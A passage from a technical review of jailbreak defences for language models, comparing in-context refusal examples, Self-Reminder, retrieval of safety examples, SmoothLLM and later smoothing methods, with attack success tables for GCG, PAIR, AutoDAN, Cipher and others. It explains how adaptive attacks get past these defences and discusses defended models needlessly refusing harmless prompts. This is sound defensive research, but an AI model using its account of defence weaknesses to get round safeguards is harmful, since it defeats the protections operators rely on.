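Wei and colleagues tested ordinary performance with GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and MT-Bench, in which a model grades answers to open-ended questions out of 10. With two examples, Vicuna's score fell from 70.3 to 69.8 on GLUE and from 6.68 to 6.59 on MT-Bench. GPT-4's score rose from 88.1 to 89.4 on GLUE and from 8.89 to 9.24 on MT-Bench. I think these changes show no clear effect, because they are small and there is no obvious reason why seeing refusals would improve GPT-4's answers. Running time increased by about 2% for Vicuna and by less than 1% for GPT-4.

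### Attacks optimised against the examples

ICD's examples are fixed text, so an attacker who knows or guesses them can include them while optimising a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues tested this by running GCG and AutoDAN on the three open models with the refusal examples in the prompt. Two examples lowered GCG's mean success rate only from 65% to 40%, and AutoDAN's from 67% to 44%. On Vicuna, GCG still succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the transferred suffixes. The attacks ran for only 100 optimisation steps, so a longer attack might succeed more often.

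They also found that many harmful examples in the user's own text can outweigh the one or two safe ones.

A defence that is this much less effective against an attacker who knows about it is still somewhat useful, since many people who try jailbreaks copy them from elsewhere. But neither the 4% figure nor any other result from transferred suffixes shows how well the defence works against a determined attacker.

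### An instruction in place of examples

Self-Reminder, the closest alternative to ICD, adds an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to produce only safe content, but gives no examples. ICD did better in nearly every cell of the table above. Against adaptive GCG, Self-Reminder lowered the mean attack success rate to 55%, while ICD lowered it to 40%.

That lead has not held up well. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared ICD with Self-Reminder on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Three of these four researchers had also worked on ICD. Averaged over the three models, transferred GCG succeeded 11.0% of the time against Self-Reminder and 9.9% against ICD, while PAIR succeeded 21.9% and 21.5% of the time. TAP, which like PAIR uses a second model to refine its prompts, succeeded slightly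 more often against ICD than against Self-Reminder. On these newer models, Self-Reminder's sentence of instructions worked about as well as ICD's example refusals.

ICD has a practical advantage on models that don't support system prompts. Zhang and colleagues couldn't run Self-Reminder on Gemma 2, for example, for this reason.

An operator can also use an instruction and examples together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added three refusals to each of two system prompts. A "role" prompt told the model that it was a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and a "task" prompt told it that its task was to give safe responses. They then used six jailbreak templates on AdvBench's requests and measured the share of safe answers:

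| Model | Role prompt | Role prompt and refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal examples strengthen role prompts, by an average of 2.2 points, and weaken task prompts, by an average of 8.7. But the first average leaves out the reasoning model and the second includes it. Averaged across all five models, the examples lower safety by 0.9 points under the role prompt and by 8.7 under the task prompt. Without the reasoning model, they raise safety by 2.2 points under the role prompt and lower it by 6.9 under the task prompt. The examples do worse with the task prompt in both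 cases, but they improve the role prompt only when the reasoning model is excluded.

I'm not convinced by their explanation that refusals reinforce a role and draw attention away from a task. They tried one wording of each prompt, and both include an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so the difference could come from some other detail of the phrasing. They also didn't test attention directly, and they describe their explanations as hypotheses.

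The reasoning-mode result is more worrying for ICD. Adding refusals made this model 13 to 16 points less safe under both prompts, the opposite of what the mixture theory predicts. The result comes from only one 8B model, and Wang and colleagues didn't test refusals without a system prompt. Still, someone planning to use ICD on a reasoning model should test it first rather than assume the older results carry over.

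### Choosing examples to suit the prompt

Fixed examples may fail because they look nothing like the attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests on three models, Skeleton Key, a jailbreak Microsoft described in 2024, succeeded 53% of the time without a defence and about 41% of the time with ICD. On Qwen2.5, ICD slightly raised the success rate. Examples built from a different jailbreak, ReNeLLM, didn't help either.

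Their alternative, Safety Context Retrieval, chooses new examples for each prompt:

1. Store a large pool of harmful requests with refusals. Chen and colleagues started with 50,000 plain requests.
2. When someone identifies a new jailbreak, apply it to a batch of harmful requests, pair the results with refusals and add them to the pool. They added 100 for each attack.
3. When a user's prompt arrives, convert it into a vector with an embedding model (a model that gives similar texts similar vectors) and find the most similar requests in the pool.
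4. Put those requests and their refusals before the user's prompt. The main version uses four.

The search works well even when the pool is large. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for nearly all the retrieved examples to come from the right attack. The average success rates over the three models were:

| Attack | No defence | ICD | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
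| Transferred GCG | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval beat ICD's fixed examples against every attack, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The retrieval prompt also tells the model to answer safely and ethically, much like Self-Reminder, and some of the improvement may have come from that instruction. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the pool already held examples of the same attack, so those two results measure how well the method handles a jailbreak after someone has reported it.

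The number of retrieved examples mattered less than their relevance. The success rate, averaged over Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, was 18.5% with two examples and 16.2% with four. This small difference is doubtful because the paper gives two figures, 15% and 21%, for ReNeLLM on Qwen2.5 with four examples.

Retrieval also removes much of ICD's appeal. The embedding model needs 29 gigabytes of GPU memory, about as much as the protected model. In a timing test on multiple-choice questions, the total time rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, or about 66%, mostly because the longer prompts took more time to process, rather than because of the search. Chen and colleagues call this manageable, and the relative increase would probably be smaller for long answers, but it is still far above ICD's original 2% overhead.

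### Whether the examples cause needless refusals

Wei and colleagues describe ICD as harmless to ordinary use, based on results from GLUE and MT-Bench. Those benchmarks aren't designed to test safe requests that sound dangerous, which a model that has just seen two refusals seems most likely to refuse by mistake.

The refusal rate with Self-Reminder can depend heavily on the test. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many words at a time instead of writing from left to right. With Self-Reminder, these models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions, but their refusal rate on XSTest rose by 8.34 percentage points from 12.22%.

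The size of the effect varies between models and tests. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a study of deceptive behaviour in software work, Self-Reminder raised refusals of harmless but alarming requests only slightly, from 6.25% to 8.50% across four models. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) reports larger losses on FalseReject, a set of harmless instructions worded like malicious ones. Vicuna's share of helpful answers fell from 79.2% to 63.9%, and Qwen3's fell from 60.0% to 45.8%.

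The wording of refusal examples may be a large part of why models refuse safe prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason. They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 256 safety examples in different formats. The copy trained on an apology followed by a reason answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the copy trained on reasons alone answered 71%. Both copies complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests, but on a second harmful set, compliance rose from 2% to 6% without the apology. With the apology moved to the end, the model answered 60% of the safe prompts.

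They argue that a stock apology teaches the model to react to alarming words, whereas a reason concerns what the request would lead to. In line with this, the model answered 80% of safe prompts when the reasons named the requested action, compared with 66% when they were vague.

Most of these results come from training, but Kim and Kim report that dropping the apology also helps when the examples are only in the prompt. The sample refusal that Wei and colleagues published for ICD opens with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", followed by a reason. This format led to the most needless refusals in Kim and Kim's tests on Llama. Rewriting the examples to give only a specific reason would take an operator very little effort, but the new examples would need testing against jailbreaks as well as on safe prompts.

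Retrieval could make needless refusals more common. In a pool of only harmful requests, the closest match to a harmless question about killing a computer process may be a question about killing a person. The model would then see that question refused just before answering. Chen and colleagues measured ordinary performance on coding, school maths and general knowledge, where such misleading matches would seldom occur.

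A pool that also contained harmless requests might avoid the problem. *Membrane* (2026) adds a memory of contrasting cases to a guard model, which decides whether to block a request. The memory reduced the guard's wrongful refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% of XSTest's safe prompts, and from 56.9% to 33.5% of a harder set. The guard still blocked about as many plainly harmful prompts as before. The same memory may not work as well with the model that writes the answers, but trying it would be sensible.

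## Altering the prompt at random and taking a vote

SmoothLLM takes its random alterations and vote from randomised smoothing, a technique for image classifiers. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise tends to disrupt an attacker's small, carefully chosen changes to the picture.

GCG's suffixes are similarly fragile. Robey and colleagues took suffixes that GCG had optimised against Vicuna and Llama 2 and altered between 5% and 20% of the characters in each. The attack success rate (ASR) fell by at least half at nearly every setting. They also report an ASR below 1% after altering 10% of the characters, but they name one kind of alteration in their text and another in their chart's caption.

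### The algorithm

An operator chooses the number of copies, N, the alteration rate, q, and one of three operations. New characters come at random from an alphabet of 100 letters, digits, punctuation marks and spaces. The prompt "How do I bake bread?" has 20 characters, so with q at 10% each operation makes two changes:

| Operation | What it does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Adds a new character after each of the chosen ones | How dox I bake bre9ad? |
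| Swap | Replaces the chosen characters with new ones | How dx I bake br9ad? |
| Patch | Replaces a run of neighbouring characters | How do I b7#e bread? |

SmoothLLM then works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and alter q% of the characters in each copy at random.
2. Run the model on every altered copy.
3. Apply the judge to each answer, with JB = 1 meaning a jailbreak.
4. Take the vote. V is 1 if the share of answers with JB = 1 is greater than a margin γ, normally 1/2, and 0 otherwise.
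5. Pick at random one of the answers whose verdict equals V, and return it.

Because the alterations can fall anywhere in the prompt, the user always gets an answer to a damaged version of it, even when the original prompt was harmless.

The method also needs a judge. Against GCG, Robey and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Checking for these phrases takes almost no compute, but any errors carry over to the defence. When they altered 20% of the characters, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. This harmless reply counted as a jailbreak because it contained no phrase from the list. With four copies or fewer, the measured ASR sometimes rose as q increased, which they attribute to such replies.

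Under step 5, SmoothLLM returns a jailbroken answer if most of the answers are jailbroken. This makes sense with a phrase list, because the list only separates refusals from everything else. A bread recipe contains no apology, so the list counts it as a jailbreak, the vote comes out as 1, and the user gets the recipe. But an operator with a judge that could reliably recognise harmful answers would do better to withhold every answer it flagged, and the vote would then add much less.

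### What voting does to the odds

Let α be the probability that the model gives a safe answer to one altered copy. The copies are independent, so the vote is like tossing N biased coins that each come up "safe" with probability α. A tie counts as safe, because V is 1 only if more than half of the answers are jailbroken. The probability that the defence succeeds is therefore

Pr[safe] = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

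where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Two values of α give very different results:

| Chance that one copy is safe | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

With α at 0.8, ten copies almost guarantee a safe answer. With α at 0.4, ten copies do slightly worse than a single copy, and a hundred nearly always fail. Voting makes the more likely outcome more certain, so running more copies can't make up for a weak alteration.

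The odd figure, 0.64 for two copies with α at 0.4, comes from the tie rule, which requires the attack to succeed on both copies.

### k-instability

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that each suffix has a breaking point. Let S be a suffix that jailbreaks the model when added to the request G, and let S′ be an altered suffix of the same length. S is k-unstable if

JB(LLM([G; S′])) = 0 exactly when S and S′ differ in at least k positions.

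So any k changes stop the attack, wherever they fall, and fewer than k never do.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM uses swaps. It replaces M = ⌊qm⌋ characters, and α is the probability that at least k of the suffix's characters end up different. With an alphabet of v characters,

α = Σᵢ [C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] × Σₗ C(i, l) × ((v − 1)/v)ˡ × (1/v)ⁱ⁻ˡ,

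where i runs from k to the smaller of M and m_S, and l runs from k to i. The square bracket is the probability that exactly i of the M replacements land in the suffix. The second sum is the probability that at least k of those i replacements really change the character, since a random replacement matches the original one time in v.

The published formula has C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i). This must be a mistake, because with the values below and q at 5%, the bracketed probabilities would add up to about 0.002 instead of one.

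The average prompt in the Llama 2 experiments had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and the alphabet had 100. At q = 5%, SmoothLLM replaces eight characters, and between four and five of them land in the suffix on average. At q = 10%, it replaces 16, and about nine land there. The corrected formula gives the following:

| Breaking point | α at q = 5% | Ten-copy vote | α at q = 10% | Ten-copy vote |
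|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.99 | over 99.9% safe | over 0.999 | over 99.9% safe |
| k = 5 | 0.50 | 62% safe | 0.99 | over 99.9% safe |
| k = 8 | 0.01 | almost never safe | 0.78 | 99% safe |

The middle and bottom rows show that the result depends heavily on k. At q = 5%, a suffix that breaks after two changes almost never gets through, while one that breaks only after eight almost always does.

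Robey and colleagues call this result a certificate, but it holds only if the suffix is k-unstable and k is small enough for the chosen q. Nobody knows k for an attack they haven't seen, and an attacker can look for suffixes with a larger k. By contrast, Erase-and-Check's guarantee requires a limit on the suffix's length but no assumption about how the suffix works.

The definition of k-instability is also unrealistically simple. Some characters in a suffix probably matter more than others, so changing two characters might break it in one place and do nothing in another. The calculation also ignores changes to the request, G, although SmoothLLM alters it along with the suffix. The definition covers only suffixes, so a fluent jailbreak, which has no suffix, need not fail after any particular number of changes.

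### The original results

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1%. Robey and colleagues also transferred Vicuna's suffixes to five closed models, where SmoothLLM cut success rates of between 1.3% and 28.7% to below 1%. For the headline comparisons, however, they tried many combinations of N and q and reported the best one for each, whereas an operator has to choose the settings before seeing the attacks.

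Even two copies, one query more than usual, made a large difference. At q = 10%, GCG's success rates were:

| Model | Undefended | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

The tie rule explains part of this. If every prompt were equally fragile, a rate of 13.9% with two copies would correspond to about 37% with one.

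These results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that altering 10% of a suffix cuts its success rate below 1%, because two copies can't do worse than one when ties count as safe. The most likely explanations are that the chart behind the claim already includes the vote, as the paper's appendix suggests, or that altering the request as well as the suffix produced confused replies that the phrase list counted as jailbreaks. Either way, the figure below 1% is a doubtful measure of how fragile a single suffix is.

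PAIR was harder to stop. SmoothLLM roughly halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. A comparison on JailbreakBench's prompts, with ten copies and q fixed at 5%, is more informative than the headline results because it uses the same settings throughout:

| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, no defence | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
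| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |
| GCG, no defence | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG, non-dictionary words removed | 10% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, but here the factor is about six. The choice of settings or judge may explain the difference. Against GCG, a perplexity filter worked just as well without extra copies of the prompt, so the main reason to choose SmoothLLM over the filter is its effect on PAIR.

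Damaging every prompt also makes answers to ordinary questions less accurate. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, patches with 20 copies and q at 5% lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Swaps, which gave the strongest results against GCG, lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 64.3% at the same settings and to 55.1% with only two copies, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

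They describe two other benchmarks as less affected, but Llama 2 scored poorly on both even without the defence. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, swaps lowered its accuracy from 33.8% to about the level of guessing. On ToxiGen, which asks whether a text is toxic, the undefended model scored 51.6%, so it had little accuracy to lose.

The SmoothLLM paper argues that the defender has the advantage in number of queries. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce a suffix, while SmoothLLM seldom uses more than 20 to defend against it. The paper puts the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but 256,000 divided by 20 is 12,800, which is closer to four. An attacker can also reuse a suffix after producing it once, whereas the operator must run extra copies of every prompt. The delay may be small if the copies run in parallel. In the paper's tests on Vicuna with swaps,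 ten copies took 4.2 seconds per prompt and two copies took 3.7.

Robey and colleagues have since made more modest claims for SmoothLLM. In the June 2024 preprint, they call it "the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaking attacks" and say that it sets the state of the art against four of them. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they call it "an algorithm" that "offers improved robustness" against the same four attacks. They still say that it resists adaptive GCG attacks.

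### Attacking a stand-in

That statement rests on an indirect test, because GCG needs gradients and SmoothLLM doesn't have any. Picking characters at random and counting votes are not differentiable operations. Averaging the gradients over many altered copies doesn't work either, because changing a few characters changes how the text splits into tokens. The copies then have different lengths, and their gradients don't line up.

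Robey and colleagues therefore attacked a stand-in for SmoothLLM that replaces whole tokens at random, which keeps every copy the same length. They used GCG to search for a suffix that would make the model begin with a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here's how", on average over N altered copies. When tested on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies, the finished suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

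This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because SmoothLLM alters characters, while the stand-in alters tokens and leaves the request intact. A suffix that survives token changes might still fail against character changes. That failure would show that the stand-in was a poor guide to SmoothLLM, but it would not rule out a better-designed suffix that could succeed.

PAIR doesn't need gradients, so it can attack the defended system directly. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, ran it directly against SmoothLLM on Vicuna. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 52% for PAIR prompts written against the undefended model. On GPT-3.5, the rates were 40% and 34%.

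Later work also found that stronger attacks get through. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) cites a JailbreakBench result in which RandomSearch succeeded 68% of the time on Vicuna with SmoothLLM, although the preprint reports a rate near zero for the same attack. RandomSearch combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by trial and error, and the template may survive alterations that would ruin the suffix.

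### Answering the original prompt

Since altering the prompt is what damages ordinary answers, one remedy is to use the altered copies only for voting. Robey and colleagues tried this with a higher margin, γ = (N − 1)/N, so that V is 1 only if all N answers are jailbroken. If V is 0, the system returns the model's answer to the original prompt. They report that this brought the score on an instruction-following benchmark back to that of the undefended model and left the protection about the same, with PAIR succeeding 43% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 47% against ordinary SmoothLLM.

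The rule can't be right as described. A GCG prompt usually gets a safe vote because the alterations ruin the suffix in most copies. If the model then answered the original prompt, the suffix would be intact, and the attack success rate on Vicuna would return to about 58%. The reported rate is 0%.

The rule works if we reverse it and use a phrase list as the judge. The system then answers the original prompt if every altered copy gets a real answer, and refuses if any copy gets a refusal. The published results fit this version much better, so the description probably swaps the two cases. Lin and colleagues use a similar rule with a majority vote.

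### Rewriting the prompt

Another remedy is to change the wording while keeping the meaning. Ji and colleagues, four of whom had worked on SmoothLLM, argue that random characters can alter a prompt so much that the model no longer understands it. Their method, SemanticSmooth, keeps the copies and the vote but has a language model rewrite each copy in one of seven ways:

- correct the spelling and grammar
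- put the verbs in the past tense
- replace verbs and nouns with synonyms
- translate the prompt into French
- summarise it
- paraphrase it
- lay it out in Markdown, a simple formatting language.

No single rewrite suits every prompt, and a summary that stops a role-play jailbreak may also drop a detail that an ordinary user needs. SemanticSmooth therefore includes a small network, the policy, that reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each rewrite. Training adjusts the policy to maximise

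(average refusal score on jailbreaks) + (average correctness score on harmless prompts),

where each refusal or correct answer scores 1 and each failure scores −1. To save time, training scores one rewrite at a time and leaves out the vote.

The protected model can do the rewriting itself, so the operator doesn't need a second model. But each copy then takes two calls, one to rewrite it and one to answer it, so ten copies take 20 calls. The attacker's text also goes into the rewriting step, and Hase and colleagues object that any model a defence relies on for rewriting or judging needs protecting too.

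### Adding noise to the embeddings

Hase and colleagues avoid the extra step by adding noise inside the model. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Their method, RESTA, makes several copies of the user's embeddings and adds random noise to each. The copies then vote on each token of the answer in turn, and the model writes the most popular one, so no judge is involved.

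The voting stops after 20 tokens because an answer that begins "Sorry, but I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal. The model then completes the answer from the original prompt and the agreed opening. Stopping early saves a lot of computation, but it might allow an attack in which the answer starts innocently and turns harmful later.

They tried several kinds of noise. The simplest changes every number in the embedding independently. "Hard directional" noise only makes the embedding longer or shorter and keeps it pointing the same way, on the theory that the direction carries most of the meaning. With ten copies, the success rates on Vicuna were:

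| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Noisy embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94% | 7% | 2% |
| PAIR | 84.1% | 65.8% | 30.4% |
| RandomSearch | 96% | 68% | 44% |

At the noise level used for the first two rows, RESTA's AlpacaEval win rate was 50.3%, compared with 27.8% for SmoothLLM and 61.5% without a defence. RESTA looks clearly better than SmoothLLM here, but Hase and colleagues chose the type and amount of noise separately for different attacks, and the RandomSearch result uses a different type from the other two. The attacks were also ready-made prompts from JailbreakBench, not adapted to RESTA. Operators can't use RESTA on a closed model because it adds noise inside the model.

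### Disrupting the prompt, then repairing it

Lin and colleagues' method, disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, randomly alters characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then applies one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites to turn the result back into normal text. The model answers each rewritten copy, and a judge labels the answer as an acceptance or a refusal. If more than half are acceptances, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise, it returns one of the refusals.

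The repair could undo the damage. Lin and colleagues argue that the damage affects only a few words, while the rewrite works on the meaning of the whole prompt. In their examples, the repaired prompts differ substantially from the originals.

The guarantee in their title applies to any defence that votes over altered copies. If α is the probability that one copy gets a refusal, the vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

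α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) ).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent results is likely to be from its expected value. For a 95% success rate, ε is 0.05, so α must be at least 0.89 with ten copies and at least 0.62 with a hundred.

The bound is not as tight as they claim, because the exact coin-tossing formula gives a 95% success rate with ten copies once α reaches about 0.70. With fewer than six copies, the bound would require α to be above 1, so it gives no guarantee for the two-copy version they also test. The bigger limitation, which also affected SmoothLLM's certificate, is that the theorem starts from α, and nobody knows α for a new attack.

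They try to fill this gap by assuming that α grows at least in proportion to the alteration rate, with a Lipschitz constant L as the slope:

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq.

However, a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change, and the argument depends on a minimum. The definition allows α to stay flat as q rises, which might happen with a role-play jailbreak that still works despite typos.

The experimental results are stronger than the theory. On Vicuna, Lin and colleagues compared the methods with rewrites chosen at random and by a trained policy:

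| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 7.4% | 42% | 56% | 25.2% |
| SemanticSmooth, trained policy | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, random choice | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 30.5% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, trained policy | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

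AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded more than a third of the time against the best defence in the table. The policy seems to matter more than disrupting the prompt. On Vicuna, the policy lowered PAIR's success rate against SemanticSmooth from 42% to 22%, and disrupting the prompt first lowered it only slightly further, to 20%. The disruption helped more on GPT-3.5, where PAIR's rate fell from 24% to 12%.

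When PAIR attacked the defended Vicuna directly, it succeeded 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% in the table. SmoothLLM took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies and 1.6 seconds with two, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single query. Against GCG on Llama 2, even two copies kept the attack's success rate at or below 1%.

In a smaller experiment with SmoothLLM, using ten copies and q at 10%, altering characters cut GCG's success rate from 95% to between 3% and 10%, while altering words cut it only to between 17% and 26%. Altering words worked better against PAIR, reducing its success rate to between 50% and 60%, compared with 72% to 78% when characters were altered. This is what one would expect if a GCG suffix depends on its exact characters and a PAIR prompt depends on its words.

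### Why alteration might work

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) suggest how the altered characters affect the model internally. Their explanation is based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They measured the total attention on the harmful request just before the model wrote its first word, and divided it by the attention the same request received without the jailbreak text. A ratio of 1 means the jailbreak text has drawn no attention away from the request.

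Hu and colleagues ran GCG for 2,000 steps on 100 AdvBench requests and four open models. On Gemma 2, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 as the attack progressed. The suffix stayed at 60 tokens, so its length can't explain the fall. They then replaced part of the added text in finished jailbreaks with the letter "x". The more they replaced, the more attention returned to the request and the less often the attack succeeded. This held for GCG, AutoDAN and an attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful compliance.

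SmoothLLM had a similar effect on GCG prompts. As Hu and colleagues raised the alteration rate from zero to 12.5%, 25% and 50%, attention on the request recovered and the attack success rate fell, on all four models. On this account, the suffix works by drawing attention away from the request, and random alterations disrupt this effect, so the model's safety training can work as usual.

However, this evidence is a correlation. Altering half of a prompt's characters also makes the request very hard to read, which would lower the success rate even if attention did not change. Hu and colleagues intervened on attention directly by making the model concentrate it on fewer tokens, and the average success rate of jailbreaks that had previously worked fell from 100% to 51%. But they point out that the model might have given harmless answers because it concentrated on the jailbreak text and missed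 the harmful request.

They also tested SmoothLLM's effect on attention only with GCG. Random alterations may return much less attention to a request hidden inside a role-play.

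## Which attacks each defence stops

Perplexity filters, Erase-and-Check and SmoothLLM were originally tested mainly against GCG's suffixes. More recent tests show how much of the protection extends to jailbreaks written in ordinary prose.

### Nine attacks on one recent model

Mia and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They built an agent, a program in which a language model can plan, use tools and keep notes in a memory, and left it unchanged while they tested 16 defences. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, chose the tools, and either it or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the final answer.

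Their jailbreak results are for Llama only and use the first 50 requests in AdvBench. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and people checked its verdicts. An attack succeeded if the answer gave usable help, such as instructions, code or specific methods. The ASRs were:

| Attack | Kind | No defence | ICD | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Reminder | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | optimised suffix | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
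| AutoDAN | readable prompt from a genetic search | 76% | 66% | 48% | 46% | 20% | 0% |
| PAIR | second model refines the prompt | 22% | 20% | 20% | 28% | 6% | 2% |
| TAP | like PAIR, with a branching search | 40% | 24% | 26% | 44% | 6% | 2% |
| DeepInception | stories within stories | 42% | 16% | 6% | 32% | 8% | 0% |
| CodeChameleon | request hidden in a coding task | 62% | 46% | 60% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
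| Cipher | conversation in a code | 40% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| ICA | examples of harmful compliance | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbroken | hand-designed tricks | 22% | 10% | 12% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 34.0% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

Since GCG fails on this model even without a defence, evidence about suffix attacks still comes mostly from older models such as Vicuna.

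ICD, SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check had almost the same average attack success rate, but they stopped different attacks, so the average doesn't show an operator which attacks would get through. Out of 450 attempts, 91 succeeded against ICD, 90 against SmoothLLM and 95 against Erase-and-Check, compared with 153 against the undefended model. Erase-and-Check cut CodeChameleon's success rate from 62% to 18%, while SmoothLLM hardly changed it. SmoothLLM stopped nearly all DeepInception attempts, 32% of which still succeeded against Erase-and-Check. ICD was the weakest of the three against AutoDAN, and none of them reduced PAIR by more than one success in 50.

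The averages also make all three defences look better than they are, because Cipher seems to be an unusually easy attack to stop. It succeeded 40% of the time without a defence and at most 6% of the time against any of the 16 defences, although they have little in common. Cipher accounts for about four points of the average improvement from each of the three defences, which is roughly a third of ICD's improvement.

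With 50 requests per attack, one answer moves a result by two points, and a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Erase-and-Check either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can't make a jailbreak more likely to work. Yet PAIR and TAP succeeded more often with it than without it, by six and four points respectively. Differences of that size probably come from chance, either in the model's answers or in the prompts that the two attacks happened to find.

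The last two columns show Self-Reminder and Paraphrase for comparison. Self-Reminder, which only adds an instruction to behave safely, let through 29 of the 450 attempts. Paraphrase, which has a language model reword the prompt before the protected model answers it, let through three. Both made the model refuse many more harmless prompts, so they aren't simply better defences. Self-Reminder also did much better than ICD here, which is unusual. Chen and colleagues found the two about equally good on three models, including Llama 3.1.

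Results for Erase-and-Check conflict too. Lin and colleagues report that it gave the strongest protection against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo of any method they compared, with a large loss of helpfulness. In the table above, it didn't help against PAIR at all. The procedure works with any filter, and a stricter filter would block more jailbreaks and more ordinary prompts, so a difference in filters may explain the conflict. Less surprisingly, Lin and colleagues found that the perplexity filter was the best defence against GCG and failed completely against PAIR.

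### The same defences on other models

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, tested ICD and SmoothLLM on two more models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They applied seven attacks to all 520 AdvBench requests, which makes chance much less of a problem, and used Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Two of the attacks also appear in Mia and colleagues' study:

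| Attack and model | No defence | ICD | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 66% | 48% |
| AutoDAN, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0% | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral-7B | 88.5% | 93.1% | 69.2% |
| PAIR, Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 50.8% | 44.6% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 67.1% | 38.8% | 57.9% |

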